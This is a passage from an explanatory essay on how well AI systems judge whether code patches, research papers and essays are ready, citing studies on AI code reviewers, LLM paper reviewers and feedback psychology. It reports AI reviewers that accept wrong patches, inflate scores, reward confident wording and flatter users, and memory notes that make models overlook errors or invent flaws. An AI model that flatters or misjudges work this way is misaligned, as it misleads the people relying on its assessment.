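The second row suggests that many of the rejected patches were close to mergeable. If 85% of the patches reached 80% progress but only 68% were mergeable, at least 17% were close but still rejected, which is more than half of all rejections. The 90% average doesn't show this by itself, because it would have been the same if 68 patches out of 100 had been perfect and the other 32 had each got 69%.

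An AI should therefore report a patch's progress and its readiness separately. A patch that is 90% finished doesn't have a 90% chance of being merged, and the remaining 10% may take a minute or a month. The free-from-60 patch is one digit away from correct, but merging it would cost the city money. The programmer may merge too early if the AI reports only "90%", or throw away a patch that needs one correction if it reports only "not ready".

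METR attributes the rejection of human patches to maintainers' personal judgement, which it says matters in the last stretch before merging. That is plausible, but the projects' standards may also have risen, and the missing automated checks may have made the maintainers more cautious. No two maintainers reviewed the same patch, so the study can't show how much of the difference comes from disagreement between maintainers. The 68% is also imprecise. With only 47 patches, chance could move it by about 13 points in either direction, and METR's margins of error don't include this.

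Even so, one maintainer's verdict is an unreliable standard for judging an AI, especially on borderline patches. If an AI calls such a patch ready and a maintainer rejects it, the AI may have made a mistake, or it may have agreed with the maintainer who originally merged the patch.

Disagreement over nearly finished patches doesn't explain away the AI results, though, because many of the AI patches needed more than a last correction. METR repeated the analysis, counting a patch as successful if it was 80% of the way to being ready to merge. After METR adjusted for the human patches, the models' scores were still only about half as high as the automated grader's.

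### Do newer models write mergeable code?

The best evidence on newer models comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. For every task, the maintainer listed what a patch has to do and divided the criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and non-blockers, such as readability. The scoring rule is:

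- if the patch fails any blocker, its score is 0;
- otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

Tidy code therefore can't make up for a fault that would stop the merge. The minimum levels in the bus essay's rubric likewise prevent strengths in one area from making up for a serious failing in another.

One of the tasks shows that code can work and still not be ready to merge. The maintainer required every warning in a program to go through a single new function before the code could be merged. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest straight to the screen. Users would see no difference, but if someone later changed the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line of these warnings would be saved.

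In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%. Claude Fable 5 later scored about 30% on the hardest tasks, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Cognition. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria. It reports scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

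The average score is a lower bound on the share of patches that clear every blocker, not a merge rate, because a patch that fails a blocker gets 0 and no patch can get more than 100. For Claude Opus 5.5, that share is at least 45.5% and may be much higher. We also can't measure progress by subtracting METR's figures from these, because the tasks are different and FrontierCode uses tests and AI graders instead of having a maintainer read each patch. But newer models clearly do better against criteria that maintainers wrote.

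### Can an AI reviewer catch what the tests miss?

Many teams now have an AI review code before anyone merges it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how often three current Claude models accept wrong patches and reject correct ones. They chose 90 AI-written patches for Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but stronger tests and a manual check of the labels suggested that 55 were wrong. They told the models to reject a patch only if it missed a requirement or had a functional fault that mattered. The models could read the project's code and run their own tests.

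| | Effort setting | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 of 55 (67%) | 2 of 35 (6%) |
| | High | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 of 55 (65%) | 2 of 35 (6%) |
| | High | 27 of 55 (49%) | 3 of 35 (9%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 of 55 (78%) | 2 of 35 (6%) |
| | High | 28 of 55 (51%) | 4 of 35 (11%) |

All three models wrongly accepted far more patches than they wrongly rejected. The AI judges of comments on student programs, described earlier, erred in the same direction. Higher effort helped, but even the best setting let through nearly half of the wrong patches. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without any reasoning beforehand, and six of them were wrong.

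In practice, most patches that pass their tests are correct. In the data Shen and colleagues used, the stronger tests rejected about one in six of the Django patches that had passed. At that rate, 1,000 passing patches would include 833 correct ones and 167 wrong ones. Opus at high effort would reject about 91 of the wrong patches and 48 of the correct ones. Of the patches it accepted, 91% would be correct, up from 83% without its review, but about a third of the patches it rejected would also be correct.

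These numbers may underestimate the models. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stronger test may have checked behaviour that the issue didn't require, so accepting some of them could have been reasonable. When Shen and colleagues left those patches out, too few remained to show that higher effort helped. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product relies on this kind of review, though the results do little to promote it.

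Asking the same reviewer again may not help much. Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort and gave each one the same verdict as before.

### Useful comments and missed defects

Real pull requests are often larger than these patches, and a reviewer has to find the fault as well as give a verdict. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) started with 174 pull requests that had introduced a bug the project later had to fix. They ran nine AI reviewers on the original pull requests and counted how often each reviewer found the known bug.

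The two best AI reviewers, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini and criticised their own reviews before finishing, found about a third of the bugs and nearly half of the serious ones. These results are better than they sound, because the projects had merged every one of these pull requests with the bug still in it.

Google's commercial tool Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the known bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful. A programmer who agrees with eight of ten comments will probably think the reviewer is thorough, and can't see what it missed. A writer could make the same mistake when an AI makes eight sensible remarks about an essay but overlooks a contradiction in it.

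The exact percentages depend on three AI judges, which decided whether a comment had found the bug and whether it was useful. The judges mostly agreed on which reviewers were better but not on how good each reviewer was. The pull requests may also have contained other bugs, and a reviewer that found one of those got credit only for a useful comment.

Results are similar when human reviewers set the standard. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) compared eight models with the human reviewers of 350 pull requests. When the models saw only the changed lines, they found 15% to 31% of the problems the reviewers had raised. They did worse when they also received the surrounding code. The models date from March 2026 or earlier.

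Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should help human reviewers rather than decide what gets merged, and the other two studies support that. An AI's rejection is worth investigating, but its approval is only weak evidence that the code has no problems, because AI reviewers miss a lot.

### Google's approval rule

Google's rule, which Willison (2019) quotes on his blog, is that reviewers should generally approve a change once it "definitely improves the overall code health" of the system, even if it isn't perfect. The developers of the tidyverse, a collection of data analysis tools, have adopted the same rule. Tidyverse's *The purpose of code review* adds that there is no perfect code, only better code. If reviewers required perfection, no one could merge anything.

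The reviewer compares the program with and without the patch, rather than comparing the patch with an ideal one. Suppose the ticket app's age limit appears in three files, and a patch corrects all three without combining them. The reviewer should approve it because the app is better than before, even if the number would ideally be in one place. The free-from-60 patch fails because it replaces one wrong fare with several others.

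Some of the human patches that METR's maintainers rejected at 80% or 90% progress might have passed under this rule, but METR didn't ask whether those patches improved the code.

The rule has limits. A copy of Google's guidelines published by Slab says a reviewer can refuse a feature that the system shouldn't have, even if it is well written. It also warns that programs often get worse through many small compromises, especially when a team is short of time. The rule also suits code better than most other work, because a maintainer can improve a patch after merging it, while a newspaper can't change an essay it has already printed.

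Google also divides approval into parts, according to a book by Google engineers. One colleague checks that the code is correct and understandable. An owner of that part of the program decides whether the change belongs there, and someone trained in the programming language checks that the code follows its conventions. Often one person does all three. An AI that can run the code has a fair chance of helping with correctness and style, but it may be unable to tell whether the team wants the feature or has anyone to maintain it.

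### Labels for blocking and minor comments

A reviewer who approves imperfect code still has comments, and the programmer needs to know which ones matter, just as a student given forty corrections does. Google's *How to write code review comments* recommends labels such as "Nit" for a minor point, "Optional" for a suggestion, and "FYI" for something to think about another time. It warns that without labels, programmers may take every comment as mandatory.

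Another set of labels, called Conventional Comments, deals with readiness more directly. In *Conventional Comments*, stevmachine explains that a comment marked "blocking" should stop the merge until someone resolves it, and that a "non-blocking" comment shouldn't stop it. The set also includes a label for praise. In *Code Reviews Comments*, Untermoser repeats the convention's advice to include some praise in each review if it is sincere, and its warning that false praise can do damage.

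A review of the free-from-60 patch might look like this:

| Comment | Label |
|---|---|
| Passengers aged 60 to 64 now travel free | Blocking |
| The age limit is in three files; consider keeping it in one | Optional |
| "Passenger" is misspelt in a note to other programmers | Nit |
| The new test for 65-year-olds checks exactly the case in the issue | Praise |

The labels can stay the same whether the pull request is a draft or marked ready, like the levels in the bus essay's rubric. On an early draft, though, the reviewer might send only the first and last comments.

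The labels also make the verdict easy to check. The patch isn't ready while any blocking comment is unresolved, and the programmer can see which ones remain. With an AI reviewer, an empty list of blocking comments is weaker evidence that the patch is ready, because the reviewer tends to miss half or more of the faults.

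## Can an AI tell whether an argument or paper is sound?

No test suite can show that an argument holds, so someone has to read it and look for a flaw that matters. Researchers have mostly tested AI models at this on research papers, because some conferences publish human reviews that the models' reviews can be compared with. The models raise many useful points, but their verdicts depend heavily on the model used and on how confidently the paper is written.

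### Gaps and fatal faults

Suppose a researcher writes a paper about a city that made its buses free. Cameras counted 8% fewer cars a year later, and the researcher concludes that free buses cut traffic.

Suppose a paper uses traffic cameras to argue that a city's new fares reduced traffic. One reviewer notices that the paper doesn't say whether the cameras stayed in the same places. The researcher fills this gap by checking the records and adding a sentence, and the claim stands. Another reviewer points out that the main bridge into the city closed for repairs during the study. This fault leaves the claim unsupported, because traffic might have fallen just as much with the old fares, and rewriting the paper can't separate the two causes.

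It isn't always obvious whether a reviewer has found a gap or a fatal fault. If the records show that half the cameras had been moved to quieter streets, what looked like a gap was a fatal fault. A fault can also invalidate a claim without invalidating the whole paper, since the researcher could still report that traffic fell and leave the cause open.

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, define soundness as a chain:

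- a result is sound if the method follows good practice and could plausibly produce it;
- a conclusion is sound if its results are sound and together support it;
- a finding is sound if its conclusions are sound and together support it;
- a paper is sound only if all its findings are.

They assume that every result and conclusion in the chain is necessary, so one bad step in ten is enough to make the finding unsound, just as one blocking fault is enough to stop a patch from being merged. The camera counts in the bus paper may be perfect, but the finding still fails at the step from "traffic fell" to "free buses made it fall".

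A common fault is overclaiming, where the finding goes further than the results. It is often the easiest fault to repair, because the author can narrow the claim. It should also be one of the easier faults for an AI to catch, because a reader can mostly check the finding against the results using the paper alone, while judging the method takes outside knowledge.

### Papers with planted faults

Dycke and Gurevych tested whether automatic reviewers notice such faults. They took 133 accepted papers from AI conferences and had GPT-4o-mini map each paper's chain of reasoning, break one link in it and change the text to match. In one paper, the model changed a claim that a method beat certain earlier systems into a claim that it beat "all existing models". In another, it added a 7% gain that no experiment supported after a real 5% gain in accuracy.

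Researchers made 391 faulty versions of papers and 540 versions with harmless edits, such as British spelling or tables moved to the end. Twelve automatic reviewers, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, then reviewed the originals and the edited versions.

A reviewer that notices a fault should write more about soundness, be less positive and give a lower score. For each of these three measures, Dycke and Gurevych calculated

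z = |F − H| / s

where F is the average change that the planted faults caused, H is the average change that the harmless edits caused, and s is how widely the changes from harmless edits varied. They then averaged the three values. As a check, they simulated a reviewer that always mentioned the fault and lowered its score, and it got 1.70. The best real reviewer got 0.13, and none of the others got above 0.08. For all 12, the effect of a planted fault was statistically indistinguishable from that of a harmless edit.

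The test measured average changes, so a few reviews may have caught a fault without affecting the result. No human reviewers read the faulty papers for comparison, and some might have missed a one-sentence overclaim. Three language-technology researchers thought that 90% of the edits in a sample damaged the paper's soundness, though they often disagreed about individual edits. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

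An earlier study found that GPT-4o-mini caught about 40% of the errors in papers. Dycke and Gurevych think it did so well because many of those errors, such as a mistake in a standard formula, could be caught from memory. A model that knows the right formula can spot the wrong one without following the paper's reasoning.

Stricter instructions can help a model find more faults, but they can also make it reject more sound work. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, using experts' judgements as the standard. With ordinary instructions, Llama 3.3 70B caught 5.4% of the unsound proposals and passed all the sound ones. With more aggressive instructions, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but passed only 74.4% of the sound ones.

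At those rates, if half the proposals in a batch were sound, about 63% of those that passed would be sound, up from 51% with the ordinary instructions. But nearly a third of the rejected proposals would also be sound, so a researcher who dropped every rejected idea would lose some good ones.

### Reviews that give almost every paper the same score

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, had GPT-4o review 540 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. They gave it the conference's guidelines and didn't tell it to be lenient or harsh. GPT-4o gave almost every paper between 6 and 7 out of 10, whatever human reviewers thought of it. Scores above 5 favour acceptance, so GPT-4o recommended accepting papers that the human reviewers would have rejected.

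For papers with little sign of AI writing, GPT-4o's scores were on average 1.6 points higher than the human reviewers', but in a sample of accepted papers they were only 0.7 points higher. The gap is therefore largest for weak papers, whose authors most need a warning. AI graders of student essays often compress their scores into a narrower range too, but seldom this much.

GPT-4o's scores were 2.2 points too high for papers that showed signs of AI writing. Sharma, Joachims and Dean found that these papers were more often weak and that GPT-4o scored weak papers of every kind too high, which is a simpler explanation than a bias towards AI writing. Among accepted papers, the difference disappeared.

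People who used AI to help write their reviews were much less lenient than AI alone. The researchers identified these reviews by their vocabulary and compared them with other reviews of the same papers. Scores in the AI-assisted reviews were about a quarter of a point higher. Reviewers may have lowered the AI's score, or used the AI only to write up their own criticisms.

GPT-4o can be too lenient when it reads a paper itself, but it was too strict when it judged papers from other people's reviews. At ICLR, a senior researcher reads all the reviews of a paper and recommends a decision. When GPT-4o did this for 230 papers, it accepted only 44, while the conference had accepted 107. All 44 were among the 107, so its approval was reliable here, but it rejected the other 63 papers that the conference had accepted.

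### Ratings from twelve models

GPT-4o is an old model, but Sharma, Joachims and Dean avoided GPT-5 because it might have seen the real reviews in training. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models, some of them newer, with human reviewers on 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another leading conference. Most models gave higher ratings than people did. Llama 3.3 70B had some of the most inflated ratings, 1.5 to 2.4 points above the human ones on a ten-point scale. GPT-5.4 rated the ICLR papers about half a point lower than people did, and GPT-5.4-mini gave lower ratings than people at both conferences.

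These averages depend on which papers the researchers chose. They balanced the ICLR 2025 sample across four groups, three of which held accepted papers, so it contained far more good papers than a normal batch of submissions. Li, Xiong and colleagues found that the models tended to overrate weaker papers, and a model with that tendency would look more generous on a normal batch.

Marked examples make an AI grader less severe on essays, but they didn't stop GPT-5-mini from rating weaker research papers too high. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave the model one reference paper for each possible score, using only papers whose human reviewers had all agreed on that score. They also told it to examine weaknesses as carefully as strengths. Its ratings of better papers were closer to people's.

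### The same research in more confident words

The wording of a paper can change an AI's verdict even when the research stays the same. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one in several styles. They instructed it to keep the claims, evidence and length the same. For example, a confident version might say that a task "poses a clear methodological challenge", while the cautious one says it "appears challenging".

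Six models then reviewed each version without seeing the others. The researchers counted a score above 4.5 out of 10 as an acceptance.

| | Average score, confident version | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
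| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7 | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 7.2 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.0 | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.1 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six models preferred the confident versions, by ratios from 1.3 to 7. Some of the changed decisions are noise, because a model rarely reviews the same paper the same way twice. Even when two versions differed only in whether they read like a native English speaker's writing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only one of them for 16% of papers. But those decisions split almost evenly between the two styles, whereas most of the decisions that changed with confidence favored the confident version. Native or non-native style made little difference to any model's scores.

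The effect was mostly a penalty for heavy hedging. The cautious versions contained about nine times as many hedges ("may", "appears to") as the originals, and all six models scored them lower. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 reliably scored the confident versions higher than the originals. The results on the page were the same in both versions, so the extra hedges did not reflect weaker evidence. In everyday papers they often do, which gives a reviewer some reason to notice them.

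Such a reviewer might give the bus paper a higher score if its author removed a justified "may", even though the change would make the paper less sound. The author could then learn to overclaim. The automatic reviewers that Dycke and Gurevych tested wouldn't have caught the change either, since they hardly reacted to overclaiming.

The table also shows that a single score means little. The models' average scores for the same papers ranged from 3.6 to 8.0, and a researcher who asked only Qwen3 VL would think nearly every submission was excellent.

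The scores still have some value. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would score the accepted one higher about 71% of the time. Its scores also agreed with human reviewers' scores slightly more than the reviewers' scores agreed with one another. But the confident wording swayed it more than it swayed any other model in the study.

Authors' names can also sway a model. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini recommended rejection about a quarter less often when it was told who had supposedly written a paper.

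### Choosing between research proposals

A proposal is harder to judge than a paper because it has no results yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them alone, discussed disagreements with a partner and then revised their scores. The test uses only judgements the researchers felt strongly about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs.

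The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would do so in 77%. Guessing would get 50%, and almost all the other models scored so close to that that their results could have been luck.

With so few pairs, each model's result could be off by about ten percentage points. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 were among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. The researchers found signs that when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how closely each one answered it, and perhaps too little to whether the research would work.

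Models that do well at other work don't necessarily do well here. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The human standard is a matter of opinion, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which one worked. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or tools to form a considered view. Li and Chen (2026) describe a related problem in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*. They showed a judge only the final texts of 26 pairs of research ideas. Each pair contained an idea as its authors had carried it out and an untested rewrite, and the judge preferred the rewrite in ten pairs. Some of those rewrites may have been better, but the judge had no way of knowing.

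### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can settle whether a proof is sound. A person or an AI writes the definitions, the theorem and every step in a formal language such as Lean. A program then checks that each step follows from the earlier ones, so confident wording doesn't affect the result.

A person still has to read a machine-checked proof, because the program can't check whether the formal theorem matches what the author meant. Drafts are even harder to judge. In Lean, an author can put a placeholder where a step is missing and come back to it later. Lean marks the proof as incomplete, but the warning doesn't show whether the missing step is false or could be filled in with a day's work.

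This kind of checking would do little for the bus paper. A program could confirm that if nothing else changed that year, free buses must have caused the fall in traffic, but it couldn't find out about the bridge.

### The points that AI reviewers do raise

The best evidence that AI comments help reviewers comes from a randomised experiment at ICLR, described by Zhu and colleagues. An AI offered comments on about 20,000 reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received them updated their reviews. The updated reviews were about 80 words longer, and judges found them more informative. The AI did not decide about papers, and reviewers could ignore any comment they thought was wrong.

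AI reviewers also raise many of the same points as people. In another study that Zhu and colleagues describe, GPT-4's comments on complete papers overlapped with those of human reviewers by 31% for papers in Nature journals and 39% for ICLR papers, about as much as two human reviewers' comments overlap. Of 308 researchers surveyed, 57% found GPT-4's comments helpful, and 82% preferred them to the reviews of at least some humans.

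An AI can get these results and still miss the planted faults, because overlap counts every point equally. Suppose a human reviewer of the bus paper complains about an unclear map, a missing comparison with other cities and the closed bridge. An AI that raises only the first two has matched most of the review but missed the reason to reject the paper.

An AI's list of problems also changes from one request to the next. When Dycke and Gurevych compared reviews of an original paper with reviews of harmlessly edited versions of it, only 27% to 57% of the points appeared in both, depending on the reviewer. A second request may turn up real problems that the first one missed.

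### When to trust the list more than the verdict

An AI's list of problems is more trustworthy than its verdict when each item points to something in the text that a person can check. If the AI says the bus paper never gives the cameras' positions, the author can check this in a minute, so a mistaken item does little harm. A score of 6 out of 10 gives the author nothing to check, and another model might have given 4 or 8.

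Some items, such as a claim that an idea is unoriginal, deserve less trust because they depend on the AI's knowledge of other research. Zhu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which models were weak at judging novelty and verifying facts. The order of the list is also less reliable than the items in it, because an AI may put a missing reference above a broken argument.

An author may get better feedback by asking the AI to list each finding with the conclusions and results behind it, quoting the passages, than by asking whether the paper is good. GPT-4o-mini made such lists for the planted-fault study, and human checkers found 77% of the pieces accurate. The author can then ask of each link whether the evidence supports the next step and what else could explain that evidence. This gives the author something to check, though Dycke and Gurevych didn't test whether it helps a model notice faults.

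The author can then sort the problems by what revision could do about them:

| Problem in the bus paper | Can revision fix it? | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't say whether the cameras moved | Yes, if the records show that they stayed put | It stands |
| It says free buses would cut traffic in any city | Yes, by claiming less | It shrinks to this city |
| The bridge closed in the same year | Only with new evidence | It fails for now |

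An AI could find the first two problems by reading the paper, but it would find the third only if it knew about the city or asked the author what else had changed that year.

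## How should an AI tell someone how ready their work is?

An AI should judge a piece of work before choosing how to tell the author about its problems. If it decides to be kind or strict first, that decision can change its verdict. The wording still matters, because the author may be nervous, in a hurry or hoping for good news.

### A procedure in seven steps

Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole, but each step has a reason.

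1. Find out the stage, the bar and the deadline. The context may show them, as when someone writes "Any thoughts before I send this to the newspaper tonight?" If it doesn't, one question is usually enough: "What is this for, and when do you need it?"
2. Judge the quality before choosing a tone. A writer's nerves are a reason to phrase the reply gently, but they don't repair the argument.
3. Say whether the work meets its bar. A writer can't tell from "promising" whether to send an essay, but can from "not ready for the newspaper yet".
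4. Name the one or two problems that decide it. A writer who gets forty comments has to guess which of them would stop publication.
5. Say what already works and should stay. Otherwise the writer may cut a good opening while repairing the rest.
6. Give the next step, and fit it to the time left.
7. Say how sure the judgement is, and why. An AI can be confident that two paragraphs conflict, because it can quote both, but it can only guess at an editor's taste.

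Naming the deciding problem is hard, and models seem to do it worse when asked for just one problem. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) had eight models comment on short stories, most of which the researchers had damaged, for example by deleting a sentence or swapping two. People then rated whether the comments would fix the story's biggest issue. The comments scored 0.44 out of 1 when the prompt asked for the one problem in the story, and 0.72 when it asked for a list and named the kinds of problem to consider.

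A list has more chances to include the biggest issue, which explains some of the gap. The models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, are also old. Still, it makes sense for an AI to list the problems first and then choose which to report, though Rashkin and colleagues didn't test the second step.

### When the person never says whether the work is finished

If someone pastes a text, writes only "thoughts?" and doesn't answer questions, the AI should say which standard it is assuming or give a verdict for each likely one. For the bus essay, it could write: "I don't know where you plan to use this. It's ready to bring to a tutorial, but a newspaper would probably turn it down because paragraphs 2 and 5 give conflicting passenger numbers."

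A reply that suits both a draft and a finished essay starts with the contradiction, then says in one sentence that the typing errors need correcting before the essay goes out.

Sometimes the work has already gone out. Shafer (2016), in *Responding to Student Writing — and Writers*, passes on Nancy Sommers's advice that comments on a final version should focus on lessons for the next paper. If the newspaper has printed the bus essay, it's too late to fix paragraph 5, but the writer can still learn to check whether two predictions agree.

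### When the person asks only for encouragement

Suppose someone shares an essay that contradicts itself and says, "Please just be nice about it, I've had an awful week." The request is reasonable, and at least one test of sycophancy allows for it. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) has its AI judge ignore flattery that the user explicitly asked for. That rule is sensible for deciding whether a model misbehaved, but flattery doesn't fix the contradiction in the essay.

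The AI can usually find something encouraging to say that is also true, such as "Your proposal is clear from the first paragraph, and it's worth carrying on with." This comment leaves out the essay's faults but doesn't say the essay is ready. If the writer replies, "Great, I'll send it tonight," the AI should say that one problem is worth fixing first, because the writer is now relying on the encouragement to decide to send the essay.

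An AI that remembers earlier conversations can also apply a request for kindness too widely. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), five Claude models talked to users who described a painful event and asked for kindness. The models wrote notes for later sessions, in which they judged unrelated work. With these notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 29% of incorrect maths solutions, up from 22%. It also preferred the user's poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%.

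A narrower note, such as "wanted encouragement about the bus essay on Tuesday", might help but may not be enough. In a different experiment, which was about permission to act without asking, Liang and colleagues found that models overgeneralised even from a plain transcript of the earlier conversation.

### The reluctance to give bad news

People find step 3 hard. Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, from keeping "mum about undesirable messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser designed a 1970 experiment to test whether people hold back news simply because it is bad. They tried to rule out other reasons, such as the messenger's relationship with the recipient or an expected punishment. *Breaking Good and Bad News* (2010) describes the effect as robust.

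People may be reluctant to give bad news because they privately fear distressing the recipient. In an experiment with 309 people, *It's More Than Self-Presentation* found that this fear fitted the results better than worry about how the messenger would look. People were just as reluctant when the recipient had contacted them by text or email as when they met face to face.

*Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback* (Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues, 2025) explains that teachers, too, sometimes soften or withhold criticism, to spare students or because of how they themselves might appear. This happens particularly with students from historically marginalised backgrounds, who then lose a chance to improve.

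These findings are about people, but language models learn from human writing and human ratings, so they may pick up the habit. A model can also include everything and still obscure its verdict, by putting it in the last line or rephrasing it as "a few things to consider". Stating the verdict in the first sentence or two makes it harder to obscure.

### Criticism between compliments

People often soften bad news by putting it between two compliments. The closest evidence comes from *The mentor's dilemma* (Cohen, Steele and Ross, 1999), in which Black and White undergraduates wrote an essay and received detailed, largely negative comments from a White reviewer. Some received only the criticism. Others also received general praise for their enthusiasm and style. A third group also read that the reviewer had high standards and believed the students could meet them.

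When students received only criticism, Black students suspected the reviewer of bias more than White students did. The difference was smaller when students also received praise, and it disappeared in the third group. *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014) reports that, in the same research, Black students responded no better to criticism with praise than to criticism alone.

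The praise in this experiment was vague and came only before the criticism, so the experiment didn't fully test the feedback sandwich. But its result is a reason to leave out compliments that are only padding.

Putting criticism between two compliments can also obscure how ready the work is. A writer who reads "Lovely opening! The argument contradicts itself. Great energy!" may count two good points and one bad one, and conclude that the essay is mostly fine.

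### High standards and assurance

Cohen and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out whether the high standards or the assurance had made the difference. With high standards alone, Black students no longer suspected more bias than White students did, but they were still less motivated. In another study that Yeager and colleagues describe, assurance alone didn't help. They suggest that a high standard by itself leaves students afraid they won't meet it, while "you can do better" may only mean going from terrible to mediocre.

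Yeager and colleagues then tried the full message in classrooms. Forty-four American students aged 12 and 13 wrote an essay about a personal hero, and their teachers commented on it as usual. The researchers attached a handwritten note from the teacher to each essay. Half the notes explained the comments by saying "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them". The others said only that the comments were there to give the student feedback.

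In this first study, the students could choose whether to revise. In a second study a year later, the teachers required 44 new students to revise, and 35 did. These are the results before any statistical adjustment:

| | High-standards note | Neutral note |
|---|---|---|
| Black students who revised (first study) | 64% | 27% |
| White students who revised (first study) | 82% | 64% |
| Black students' final score out of 15 (second study) | 11.50 | 9.33 |
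| White students' final score out of 15 (second study) | 12.13 | 11.55 |

After adjusting for first-draft scores and other differences, the researchers estimated revision rates of 71% and 17% for Black students, but these figures come from very few people. The unadjusted percentages match seven of 11 students and three of 11, and chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as that unadjusted one about one time in five.

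The second study makes the effect more believable. Graders who didn't know which note a student had received also gave Black students' revisions higher scores after the high-standards note. White students' gains in both studies were small enough to be due to chance.

Troy, Moua and Van Boekel (2024) later tried to reproduce the result by randomly assigning 94 undergraduates to a similar message or a control message, but didn't find the earlier effect. University students differ from 12-year-olds, so this doesn't refute the school studies, but it suggests the message won't work everywhere. Troy and colleagues also concluded that strong relationships are central to feedback, and an AI reading a pasted draft usually has no relationship with the writer.

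An AI that has seen one draft would also have trouble giving the message honestly, since it doesn't know what the writer can do. Yeager and colleagues included only students with B and C averages, because they feared the note would seem insincere to students with lower grades and odd to those with As.

An AI can still name the standard and base its assurance on the work: "The newspaper wants an argument that doesn't contradict itself. You have time to fix this one, and your opening is clear enough to build on." The writer can check this assurance, though it is less stirring than the teachers' note.

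### How people react to a critical AI

People tend to like an AI less when it puts accuracy before agreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had instructions to be objective, one to be mildly flattering and one to be strongly flattering, while the fourth had no such instructions.

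People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, although it was instructed to stay respectful. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly flattering version, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the model without special instructions. Neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the model without special instructions, which already agreed with users a lot.

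In a second experiment, 198 other people wrote two emails, one complaining about being sent the wrong headphones. They received comments from one of the four versions and revised their emails. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with about seven for those who used the mildly flattering version.

The longer revisions weren't clearly better. On a 0-to-5 scale, the average gain ranged from 0.24 points with strong flattery to 0.34 with the objective version, and final quality didn't differ significantly. The emails were short and perhaps too easy to reveal a difference, and an AI graded them. The experiment doesn't show that flattering feedback helps people less.

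It is also unclear what people disliked about the objective version. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed both how much the AI agreed and how warm it sounded. If people disliked the coldness, an AI could give the same verdict more warmly and lose less approval. The ratings come from discussions of opinions, so people may react differently to comments on their writing.

### Invented faults and buried ones

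Someone who has suffered from flattery may want a ruthless critic, but then the AI may start to invent faults. Liang and colleagues also tested notes from conversations in which users described harm from uncritical feedback, such as a failed exam. In later sessions, the models judged 40 sound arguments. Without the notes, each model claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of them. With the notes, four of the five models did so far more often:

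| | Sound arguments in which the model claimed a flaw |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% |

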